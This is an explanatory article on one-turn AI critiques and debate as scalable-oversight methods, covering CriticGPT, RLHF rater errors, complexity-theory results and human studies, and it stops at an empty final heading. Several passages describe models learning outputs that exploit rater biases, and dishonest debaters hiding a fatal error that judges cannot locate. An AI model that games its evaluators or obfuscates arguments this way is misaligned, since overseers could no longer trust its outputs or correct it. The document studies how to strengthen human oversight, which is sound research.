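# One-Turn AI Critiques as a Tool for Human Oversight

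## What a one-turn critique is and why people need help checking AI outputs

A one-turn critique is a method for checking an AI system's answer. After the system answers, a second model (or the same one again) writes a single critique, and a person decides whether to accept the answer. Nobody replies to the critique. The model that writes the critique is called the critic, and the person is called the judge, though researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge to save money.

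*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example in which a user asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's function looks careful. It converts the path to absolute form, which defeats tricks such as "/safedir/../etc", then uses startswith() to test whether the result begins with "/safedir", and raises an error if it doesn't. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques, attaches a comment to the line with the test. According to the comment, the test is insecure because an attacker could use a directory with a similar name or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another place on the disk).

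Both objections are right. The path /safedir_old/passwords.txt is outside /safedir, but the function allows it because it begins with the same eight characters. The conversion to absolute form also doesn't follow symbolic links, so a link inside /safedir can lead anywhere. A reader who has the comment can confirm the naming problem in a minute by trying that path, but without the comment they would have to think of the path themselves. The only replacement the comment recommends by name, os.path.commonpath(), fixes the naming problem but not the symbolic link problem, because it also compares only text. A programmer who pasted it in without thinking would still have an insecure function.

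### Why raters miss flaws, and why that matters

Much of the worry about missed flaws comes from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same request and mark which are better. The developer trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict those marks, then adjusts the main model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. The method works because people can usually judge work faster than they can produce it.

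The reward depends on the rater's opinion of the response, which can be wrong. A hurried rater who saw the file-access function without the comment would probably rate it highly because it has a visible safety check, and training would then make such checks more common. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) write in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model may learn to give solutions that look good to the evaluator but have systematic flaws that exploit human biases. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a fundamental limitation of RLHF is its assumption that people can evaluate accurately.

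*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes some errors in human feedback to limited time, attention and care. It also notes that knowledge workers increasingly pass their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of having a person check. More care would fix these problems, but the paper adds that people give poor feedback on hard tasks even with perfect information and plenty of time. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) points out that checking gets harder as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtler.

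### Where the idea came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named this problem scalable oversight before anyone proposed critics as a remedy, and explained it with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the user would spend a few hours inspecting each cleaned office and report how happy they were with it. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug would pass that check, even though a careful inspection would leave the user unhappy. The paper mostly suggested ways to get more out of a small number of careful evaluations, such as having the robot learn which quick checks predict the user's careful verdict.

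Two proposals from 2018 gave human evaluators help from AI. One of them, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), starts by ranking tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge the results of others that they can't do themselves. Harder still are tasks where the answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect. For these, a system could learn to point out flaws as well as give answers, which is a one-turn critique. Because a stated flaw can have flaws of its own, and so can the objection to it, Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two AI systems take turns making statements and a human picks the winner. In an idealised mathematical version, debate can settle harder questions than a single exchange can.

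*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which developers first train assistants on narrow tasks that people can evaluate, then use those assistants to help people evaluate a more capable system. For an AI that writes fantasy novels, the assistants might summarise the plot and check the grammar so that the user needn't read the whole book. The paper mentions critique only briefly, when it describes one agent planning how to divide up an evaluation and another pointing out what the plan omits. McAleese and colleagues later described their critic as only the first step of recursive reward modeling.

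The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted since 2016, when Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising AI with limited evaluator time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Critiques might help with either problem. Given enough time, a skilled judge could check every objection, but a judge without the relevant skills might still be unable to.

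It is unclear how much any of this is used in actual training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labeling work, but that was a statement of plans.

### What the judge sees

Experiments on critiques and debates compare several arrangements, or protocols, which differ in what reaches the judge.

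| Protocol | What the judge has to go on | Criticism of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | The question and one proposed answer | None |
| Consultancy | One AI's case for an answer that the experimenter assigned, often with replies to the judge's questions | None |
| Open consultancy | One AI's case for an answer that it chose or generated itself | None |
| One-turn critique | The question, one answer and one critique of that answer | One critique, with no reply |
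| One argument per side, no replies | Two rival answers and a separate argument for each | Only by implication |
| Multi-turn debate | Arguments from two opposing AIs, with rebuttals | Repeated, and open to reply |

It matters which kind of consultancy a study uses. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assign their consultant the wrong answer half the time, to simulate a worst case in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that this can make consultancy artificially weak, since the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given, so they compare debate with open consultancy instead.

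Open consultancy is also closer to everyday use, where the model has usually picked the answer itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the judge in a consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) starts from the same situation and studies people who face open consultancy, either by itself or with an added intervention.

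Labels vary between papers, so the set-up is worth checking. Judges can question a consultant in Kenton and colleagues' study but only read in Elasky and colleagues'. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) has a separate protocol called "Propaganda" for a single one-sided speech. The unaided baseline also varies, with the judge sometimes reading a finished answer and sometimes having to answer the question alone.

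Critics also differ in whether they are allowed to agree with the answer. Saunders and colleagues make their critic object even to a perfect answer, and use a separate score for whether the answer has any flaw. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree. If a critic must always object, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to rely on what the objection contains.

Confusing a one-turn critique with a one-turn debate is a more serious mistake. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debates with one argument per side. Human writers read a long passage, usually a science fiction story, and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. A judge who had 90 seconds with the passage saw both arguments side by side and chose an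 answer. The two arguments were independent, and Parrish and colleagues suggest that this may matter because debate's strength might come from counter-arguments that point out the other side's flaws. For that reason, their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments.

A critique targets a particular answer, so it names the deficiencies immediately. In a one-turn debate between two options, exactly one of which is right, one side always argues for a falsehood, and a judge who guesses will be right half the time. With a critique, the answer may be perfectly good, and an honest critic may have nothing serious to report. A judge who rejects the answer has no other answer to choose. So the success or failure of one-turn debate doesn't show whether one-turn critiques work.

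Irving and colleagues give a holiday example that includes both a critique and a rebuttal. Alice recommends that the judge go to Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice then offers a critique of Bob's answer: the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob rebuts this by saying that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who hears only Alice's objection chooses Alaska, but may well choose Bali after hearing Bob's reply. A one-turn critique always ends with the objection, so the judge has to think of the expedited service unaided.

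### Counting the errors

A judge can accept a flawed answer (a false positive) or reject a sound one (a false negative). Elasky and colleagues consider false positives the greater danger in training, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. The balance may differ in other settings, such as programming, where a bad critique can lead someone to throw away working code.

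The critic should be measured separately, by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of real flaws it points out, and precision is the share of its objections that are real flaws. Suppose an answer has four flaws and the critic raises five objections, three of them real. Its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5. Each of the other two objections is either a hallucinated flaw, which is a problem that doesn't exist, or a nitpick, which is a problem that doesn't matter. A critic could raise its recall by listing every conceivable complaint, but its precision would fall sharply.

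Nobody has a full list of the flaws in real code, so McAleese and colleagues approximate these measures with ratings. Contractors score each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it covers all the clear and severe problems, whether it catches a particular known bug, and whether it contains hallucinated bugs or nitpicks. Real flaws can be hard to tell from false alarms. For example, the file-access function raises an exception called FileAccessError, which isn't built into Python. A critique that objects to this has found a real flaw only if the rest of the program never defines the exception.

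Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a judge's verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are sound and 20 are flawed. A judge who accepts every answer is right 80% of the time but catches none of the flawed ones. A judge who rejects 10 of the flawed answers and mistakenly rejects 10 of the sound ones is also right 80% of the time.

Macro-F1 separates the two. It starts from a score called F1, which combines precision and recall:

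F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the judge's verdicts, precision on the class "flawed" is the share of rejected answers that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed answers that the judge rejects. Each class, "flawed" and "sound", has its own F1, computed from its precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.89 on sound answers and 0 on flawed ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. The other judge scores 0.875 and 0.5, for a macro-F1 of 0.69. Elasky and colleagues chose this measure because the share of correct answers varies between tasks and because a protocol can make judges more inclined to agree.

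### Checking a flaw and finding one

One-turn critique depends on the idea that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. As Saunders and colleagues put it, "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." Leike and colleagues assume more broadly that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They make an exception for tasks with very simple outputs, such as yes-or-no questions, unless the user also asks for an explanation. A critic that only labels an answer "flawed" has given a yes-or-no answer, so it must also describe the flaw for the judge to check.

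How much a critique helps with checking depends on the flaw. The judge can check the naming problem in the file-access function with one test. But if a critique says that a summary omits the most important event, the judge has to go back to the whole text. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT dealt with errors that a comment can point to in one place, but OpenAI concedes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. Some tasks may also be so complex that even an expert with a model's help can't evaluate them correctly.

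Three things can fail on the way from a flawed answer to a correct verdict:

- The critic misses the flaw. It might have complained about variable names and passed over startswith().
- The critic misstates the flaw. It might have called the function "insecure" without mentioning similar directory names or symbolic links, or blamed the wrong line.
- The judge does not check the objection, and either waves it away or accepts it on trust.

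These failures compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic notices the flaw in 80% of flawed answers and states it properly in 90% of those cases, and that the judge checks properly 70% of the time. The whole process then works for only about half of flawed answers (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504), even though each step usually succeeds.

Even with a better critic, the judge still has to check the critique. A judge who believes every critique repeats all the critic's mistakes, including the false alarms, and one who ignores critiques gains nothing over seeing the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues describe the choice as treating the critic's speech either as a claim to verify or as testimony to summarise. In the file-access case, verifying means running the function on /safedir_old/passwords.txt and seeing whether the file opens.

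## What theory says one critique can settle and what needs more turns

Irving and colleagues based much of their case for debate on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with H, a fast program that never makes a mistake, and gave the debating AI systems unlimited computing power. They then asked how hard a problem H can judge correctly if it receives an answer, then a critique, then a rebuttal, and so on.

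"Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while a search through every string of 100 bits takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, which is too many to be practical.

The problems H can solve without help form the class P. "How long is this delivery route?" is in P because H only has to add up distances. If H also receives a proposed answer, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check even if they are slow to find. "Is there a route through these stops shorter than 500 km?" is in NP because one such route proves that the answer is yes. With one critique as well, H can handle Σ₂P ("sigma-two-P"), the second level of a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy, and each further turn adds a level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially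 with the length of the question, H can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What reaches the judge | When the verdict is yes | Class | Matching way to train an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P | Imitate people's answers |
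| An answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reward answers that people approve (RLHF) |
| An answer and one critique | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Reward answers that survive a critique |
| An answer, a critique and a rebuttal | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P | Three-step debate |
| Polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Full debate |

The formula for a one-turn critique is that there is an answer x such that, for every critique y, the judge still accepts x. Saunders and colleagues argue that critiques are therefore the natural kind of help to give a judge, because the standard hardest problem in Σ₂P is almost exactly that of finding an answer with no critique the judge would recognise as valid.

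Most computer scientists believe these classes are different, but nobody has proved it. Even P and PSPACE could in principle turn out to be the same. Irving and colleagues describe the comparison as an analogy, and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

### A delivery schedule and a chess position

Suppose a van leaves a depot, makes ten deliveries and returns, and an AI system claims to have found the cheapest schedule. There are 1,814,400 possible round trips (10!/2, if driving a loop backwards costs the same), so a judge with a calculator can't confirm the claim. With twenty deliveries there are more than 10¹⁸. If the claim is false, though, a single critique can show it by giving a cheaper schedule. The judge adds up the costs of the eleven legs in each route, checks that the new route visits every stop, and rejects the claim. In the notation above,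 x is the schedule, y is the rival schedule, and H accepts x unless y is complete and cheaper.

A rejection here comes with proof, because the critic has found a cheaper schedule. An acceptance means only that the critic didn't find one, which is good evidence that none exists if the critic searches well, but very little evidence otherwise.

Now suppose the system claims that White can force checkmate within ten moves from some chess position. The system names White's first move and the critic names Black's best reply. The judge then has to decide whether White can force checkmate within nine moves from the new position, which is hardly any easier. The claim has the form "White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a move such that, for every reply by Black…", so a judge who knows only the rules can't give a verdict until the two sides have played to the end.

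Playing to the end takes little time. If each side has about thirty legal moves at each turn, there are about 10²⁸ ways to play the nineteen moves (ten by White and nine by Black), but the judge only has to watch one game. Irving and colleagues use the game of Go to make the same point: a novice who couldn't assess a single move by a strong program can still count the score at the end. One game is evidence about all the others only if both players are strong. (Complexity classes concern problems that can grow, so the formal result covers games on boards of any size with a limit on the number of moves, not ordinary chess.)

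The system could try to avoid the long exchange by giving White's complete plan at the start, with a response to everything Black might do. One critique would then be enough, since the critic would only have to name a sequence of Black moves that beats the plan. But the plan would have to cover 30⁹ sequences, or about 20 trillion, and nobody could write that out, so one critique can't settle the chess question.

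Irving and colleagues also give a non-game example, counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. If a system claims 78,500, a critic that replies "78,498" gives the judge nothing to check. In a debate, the system would have to say how many primes are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, so the critic points to it and the system has to split that half again. After about twenty splits they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

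### When a rebuttal is needed

All of this relies on H giving the right verdict from the question, the answer and the critique alone. In the delivery example, suppose the critic proposes a route that saves £14 by crossing a bridge, but the van is too heavy for that bridge. If the weight limit is in the judge's paperwork, a careful judge will notice and dismiss the critique. If it isn't, the judge will add up the costs, find that the new route is cheaper, and reject the best schedule, just as the judge in the holiday example chose Alaska without hearing about the expedited passport service.

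Letting the system reply adds a third step to the formula, which now requires that for every critique y there is a rebuttal z that satisfies the judge. One critique is therefore enough if the judge can recognize a false objection unaided, but if the judge would need more information to do so, the system must be able to reply. The rebuttal may also be false, so Irving and colleagues end the debate when one side concedes that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. Whether people judge better after the extra turns has to be tested by experiment.

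A debate also needs more turns when the judge can't understand a critique at all. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the other debater replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge can't assess either statement, so the debate has to continue until the dispute comes down to a single inference that the judge can check by its form, even without knowing what all the words mean. The critic can't keep switching to new objections, because it has committed to where the *first* mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this kind of check, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but isn't.

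The critic's ability matters just as much as the judge's. "For every critique" covers every objection anyone could raise, but a real critic raises only the ones it finds. It may also recognise a flaw it can't put into words. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a person who can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular cat isn't a dog.

### Errors that nobody can locate

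In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, with other people as judges. Most of the questions were about simple but counterintuitive physics, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

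An argument with 1,000 steps can reach a false conclusion even though every step looks reasonable. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but neither side knows which step is wrong. If the honest debater has to point to the error, a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The argument then looks sound to the judge, because the honest debater wouldn't be able to find an error in a sound argument either.

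For example, fast tests can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. If the number is the product of two large primes, no publicly known method will find them in a practical amount of time. Suppose a dishonest system claims that the number is prime because nothing in the lower half of the range of possible factors divides it and nothing in the upper half does. One of those statements is false. The critic can show that the number isn't prime, but it can't identify the false statement without finding a factor. The halving method that worked for counting primes doesn't help here because the critic can't tell which half to choose.

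In this case, the critic can ignore the argument and show the judge the result of the fast test. It can do this in a one-turn critique if the rules let it attack the conclusion directly. This approach fails when the critic has no short disproof of its own, or has one that the judge can't follow.

Judges can limit the damage by reporting low confidence after a confusing debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* has them give probabilities for this reason. In the worst case, they could decide only when one side has positively proved its point, but this would lose some of debate's theoretical power. In the delivery example, they would struggle to confirm that a schedule is the cheapest, because there is usually no short proof of it, only the critic's failure to find a better one.

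### Making the answer show its work

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem for a large class of tasks by making the answering system write out every step of its computation. Their simplest protocol is a one-turn critique in which a second system names the location of a supposed mistake and the judge checks only that location.

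If the computation takes T steps, each honest system needs slightly more than T steps, in proportion to T log T, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however large T is. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest systems and the judge can finish their work in a reasonable time. In the paper's example, a language model drafts a long legal contract, and a human rater needs to read only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

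Obfuscation doesn't work here because the honest critic can redo the whole computation. Every step is either mechanical or a human judgement that the critic can predict, so the critic compares its own transcript with the other system's and points to the first line where they differ. The critic in the thousand-step argument above couldn't do this because it had no way to evaluate the steps.

The judge's own questions can't fully replace the critic. Classical theorems show that a judge can verify very hard computations by questioning a single untrusted system, but only if the task has an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that those theorems don't apply when some of the steps depend on human judgement, and that competition between two systems gets around this.

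The judge can get by with reading very little of the exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to look at. Suppose the answering system lists the result of every elementary logical operation in a circuit, and the critic names one as wrong. The judge reads which operation the critic named, its claimed result and its two inputs. With a million operations, that is about 23 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 + 3). Even for problems in PSPACE, the amount of reading grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, although the debaters may have to write vastly more. So in theory extra turns add very little to what the judge must read. However, the paper assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't deal with critics that can't find the error.

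Because human judgements also vary between people, the 2023 paper has a second protocol in which the answering system predicts how people would split. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, it might predict that three quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in one study. If the critic disputes the prediction, raters vote on that one question, and the answering system wins if the result is close enough to three quarters. The correct side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

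The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the work, provided that small errors in individual judgements can't add up to a large change in the conclusion, but it can still be enormous. The protocol as printed requires 192d² log 100 ratings, where d is 150 if a small shift in people's judgements changes the conclusion by no more than the same amount. With a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million ratings of a single disputed question. The constants may well be much larger than necessary, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

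The larger assumptions are about what the systems and the judges can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a written argument that people could have checked in full, given a great deal of time, and systems that predict human judgements very accurately. They let those human judgements define the right answer, and leave open what happens if people are wrong about some of the steps. People check disputed steps only during training. Once the system is in use, its answer stands unless the critic objects.

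Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to try to deal with arguments whose steps the critic can't evaluate with certainty. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the problem arises in debates that break a hard question into easier ones, where a dishonest debater can, with little effort, force an honest opponent to do an unmanageable amount of work. In the new protocol, one system (the prover) splits its claim into smaller claims. The other (the estimator) gives each of them a probability, but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then has to challenge one of the estimates.

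In the thousand-step argument, if the estimator gives every step a 99.9% chance of being right and the steps are independent, there is only about a 37% chance that they are all right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A dishonest prover can't show that any particular estimate is too low if it doesn't know where its own error is. But an honest prover with 1,000 correct steps could face the same estimates, and would have to convince the judge that some of those 99.9% figures should have been 100%.

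The theorem therefore has a stability condition. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, as long as it has an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the estimates change slightly. A long chain in which every step must hold doesn't meet this condition. We don't know how many important questions have a stable argument, so it would be wrong to treat obfuscated arguments as a solved problem.

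### A judge who makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) drops the assumption that the judge carries out every check correctly. In its protocol, a person questions one AI system about a fixed claim, without a critic. The person checks each reply, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

The analysis uses two bounds for each round. The first, q, is the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does properly. The second, c, is the smallest chance that the person does the check properly. In the worst case a bungled check always lets a false claim through, so the chance that a false claim survives one round is at most

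1 − c(1 − q).

Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time (q = 0.5) and the person does 95% of checks properly (c = 0.95). A false claim then has at most a 52.5% chance of surviving one round and at most a 4% chance of surviving five. But a true claim has to survive those rounds too. Even if the AI system always replies adequately, the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes falls from 95% after one round to 77% after five (0.95⁵). If the person does 99% of checks properly, the five-round figures improve to 3.3% for a false claim and 95% for a true one.

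More rounds therefore make a review less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one, so a review can be too long as well as too short. In one of the paper's examples, q is 0.2, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points each round. If the review may accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, the bounds guarantee that any review of two to eleven rounds meets both limits. The guarantee doesn't require independent rounds, and it holds even if the AI system adapts its replies to earlier questions.

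Several small checks can also be more reliable than one big one. The paper compares two ways to verify the product of two matrices. Multiplying them again is an exact check, but under the paper's assumptions about mental effort, a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of wrong products get through. Five quick randomised checks with the same total effort let through at most 3.3%. This result depends heavily on the assumed effort. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as the paper assumes, its error bound falls to 3.4% and both methods meet the 5% target.

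Random checks are much less useful when the flaw is in one place among many. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and it breaks just one. A randomly chosen check has a one in a hundred chance of testing that requirement. If a person does 90% of checks correctly, it takes more than 300 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. A good schedule is unlikely to pass that many, because the person would probably reject it by mistake at least once.

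A critic would help a great deal here, because if it names the two sessions that clash, one check replaces hundreds. The drawback is that q then depends on how good the critic is, whereas anyone can work out q for the random method from the list of requirements. Even with a perfect critic, a judge who gets one check in ten wrong may still accept up to 10% of the bad schedules after a single critique.

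### From theorems to people and models

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. The theorems show what follows if judges, critics and arguments have certain properties, but the values of c for a tired programmer or q for a given critic must be measured. An average success rate isn't enough for the fallible-judge analysis, because its bounds must hold after every possible exchange, including one in which the AI system has presented accurate evidence in a confusing way. That analysis assumes all its human parameters and had no human participants.

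A method that ranks higher in the theoretical hierarchy may not work better in practice. Saunders and colleagues tested this with pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. One method used a model's direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw. The other had the model write several critiques of each summary and used the score of the best one, with a second model score in place of a person's judgment of whether the critique was helpful. The critique method is a level higher in theory, but it never did as well as the direct estimate and seemed to level off below it as the number of critiques grew. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the scores may have favoured nitpicks over serious flaws, and they don't rule out better results with larger models.

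*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also reports simulations in which one AI model questioned another without the checks that the theorems require. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones unchanged. On the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. The difference between those last two figures could be chance, but a judge that accepts wrong answers at least as often as right ones would gain nothing from requiring an answer to pass the same kind of questioning several times.

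## Experiments in which people look for errors with a critique in hand

OpenAI ran the two best-known experiments on how people use model-written critiques and published them in 2022 and 2024. The models that wrote the critiques are far behind current ones, so how often they caught errors is now mostly of historical interest. How people use critiques may have changed less, and most human studies from 2025 and 2026 tested other kinds of help.

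### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues ran the first large test, on summaries that cover one aspect of a text. In one example, the task was to identify the setting of a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. The model answered that it was a medieval kingdom, which didn't account for the last line, where the king is named as "Minecraft Steve". The critique said that the answer should mention the video game.

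In the experiment, paid labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary of a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Each question came with three summaries. The model that wrote the critiques also wrote one summary. A labeler wrote the second honestly, then wrote the third to mislead, with a flaw that would be hard to detect. Six labelers worked on each question, so each summary had one reader with critiques and one without.

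Labelers saw a list of up to eight critiques, ranked by the model's own estimate of how useful they were. They could click on a critique to copy it into their own list and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the ones they used. Unlike in a strict one-turn critique, they had several objections to choose from, and a single one would probably have helped less. In an earlier trial, labelers found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary unaided, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

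In the main experiment, labelers given AI critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% unaided, and rated those summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, down from 5.6. Minor complaints and complaints about omissions increased most, but labelers also reported more major errors and more inaccuracies.

It's hard to tell from these numbers whether the critiques made labelers more accurate or just more critical. A labeler who believes a bad critique of a good summary also reports an extra flaw and gives a lower rating, and summaries have no answer key that would expose the mistake. This is why Saunders and colleagues needed the misleading summaries, where the person who planted a flaw could check whether anyone else had found it.

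Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when they had eight critiques to choose from. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The people who planted the flaws also judged whether the labelers' other complaints were valid. The valid share was 73% without critiques and 71% with them, so the critiques don't seem to have made labelers careless. But the critiques did make labelers complain more. Valid complaints per misleading summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. That increase could matter a lot if a single false objection is enough to make a rater reject a good summary.

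The task wasn't hard for people. It took them up to about ten minutes, and they could have read the whole passage. Saunders and colleagues warn that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. (Later, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people judge AI answers and self-critiques on exam questions that were beyond most of them.) The critic had also learned from critiques by the same pool of labelers, so it mostly reminded them of objections they could have made themselves. The result is good evidence that critiques help people who are short of time or attention, but much weaker evidence about people who lack the necessary skills.

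### Code reviews with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues chose a harder task, reviewing Python code written by ChatGPT. Their reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The programs were usually short, and each was a single file.

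The experiment used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded their changes. For the second, McAleese and colleagues collected programs that a rater had marked down during ChatGPT's training because of a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot, but they weren't mistakes that a model had made. The second set contains real model errors, but only errors that a person had already caught.

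Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. For the naturally occurring bugs, other contractors who compared the critiques without knowing who had written them preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time.

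McAleese and colleagues tested a person and a critic together by giving contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

On the naturally occurring bugs, these teams wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people did alone. The teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT by itself, but they made fewer false or trivial objections than it did, although still more than people working alone. Raters preferred the team's critique to a person's 60% of the time, and they preferred CriticGPT's to a person's about as often.

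One of the paper's sample critiques concerns a short program that encrypts and decrypts text. One comment correctly objects that the program throws away the authentication tag, a piece of data that lets the recipient detect tampering. Another says that the program imports its encryption library under the wrong name. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug. The comment about the name is probably one, because the name the program uses is the library's default. A contractor who knows the library, or looks it up, can delete that comment and keep the other. But if the critic had missed the authentication tag, a contractor who mostly kept and deleted comments wouldn't have added a comment about it.

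McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that raters had missed. They ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training examples, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

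The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% doesn't, so the gap doesn't show that reading a critique makes people four times as good at spotting errors. Suppose the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including every answer a second rater would have marked down anyway. The rate among flagged answers would then be 24% even if nobody read the critiques. The critic probably both picked out worse answers and showed people what was wrong with them. Some of the downgrades may also have been mistakes, since a reviewer can believe a false objection. Still, a developer with millions of ratings to check would save a lot of effort by starting with the answers that the critic flags.

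### Finding more flaws and giving better verdicts

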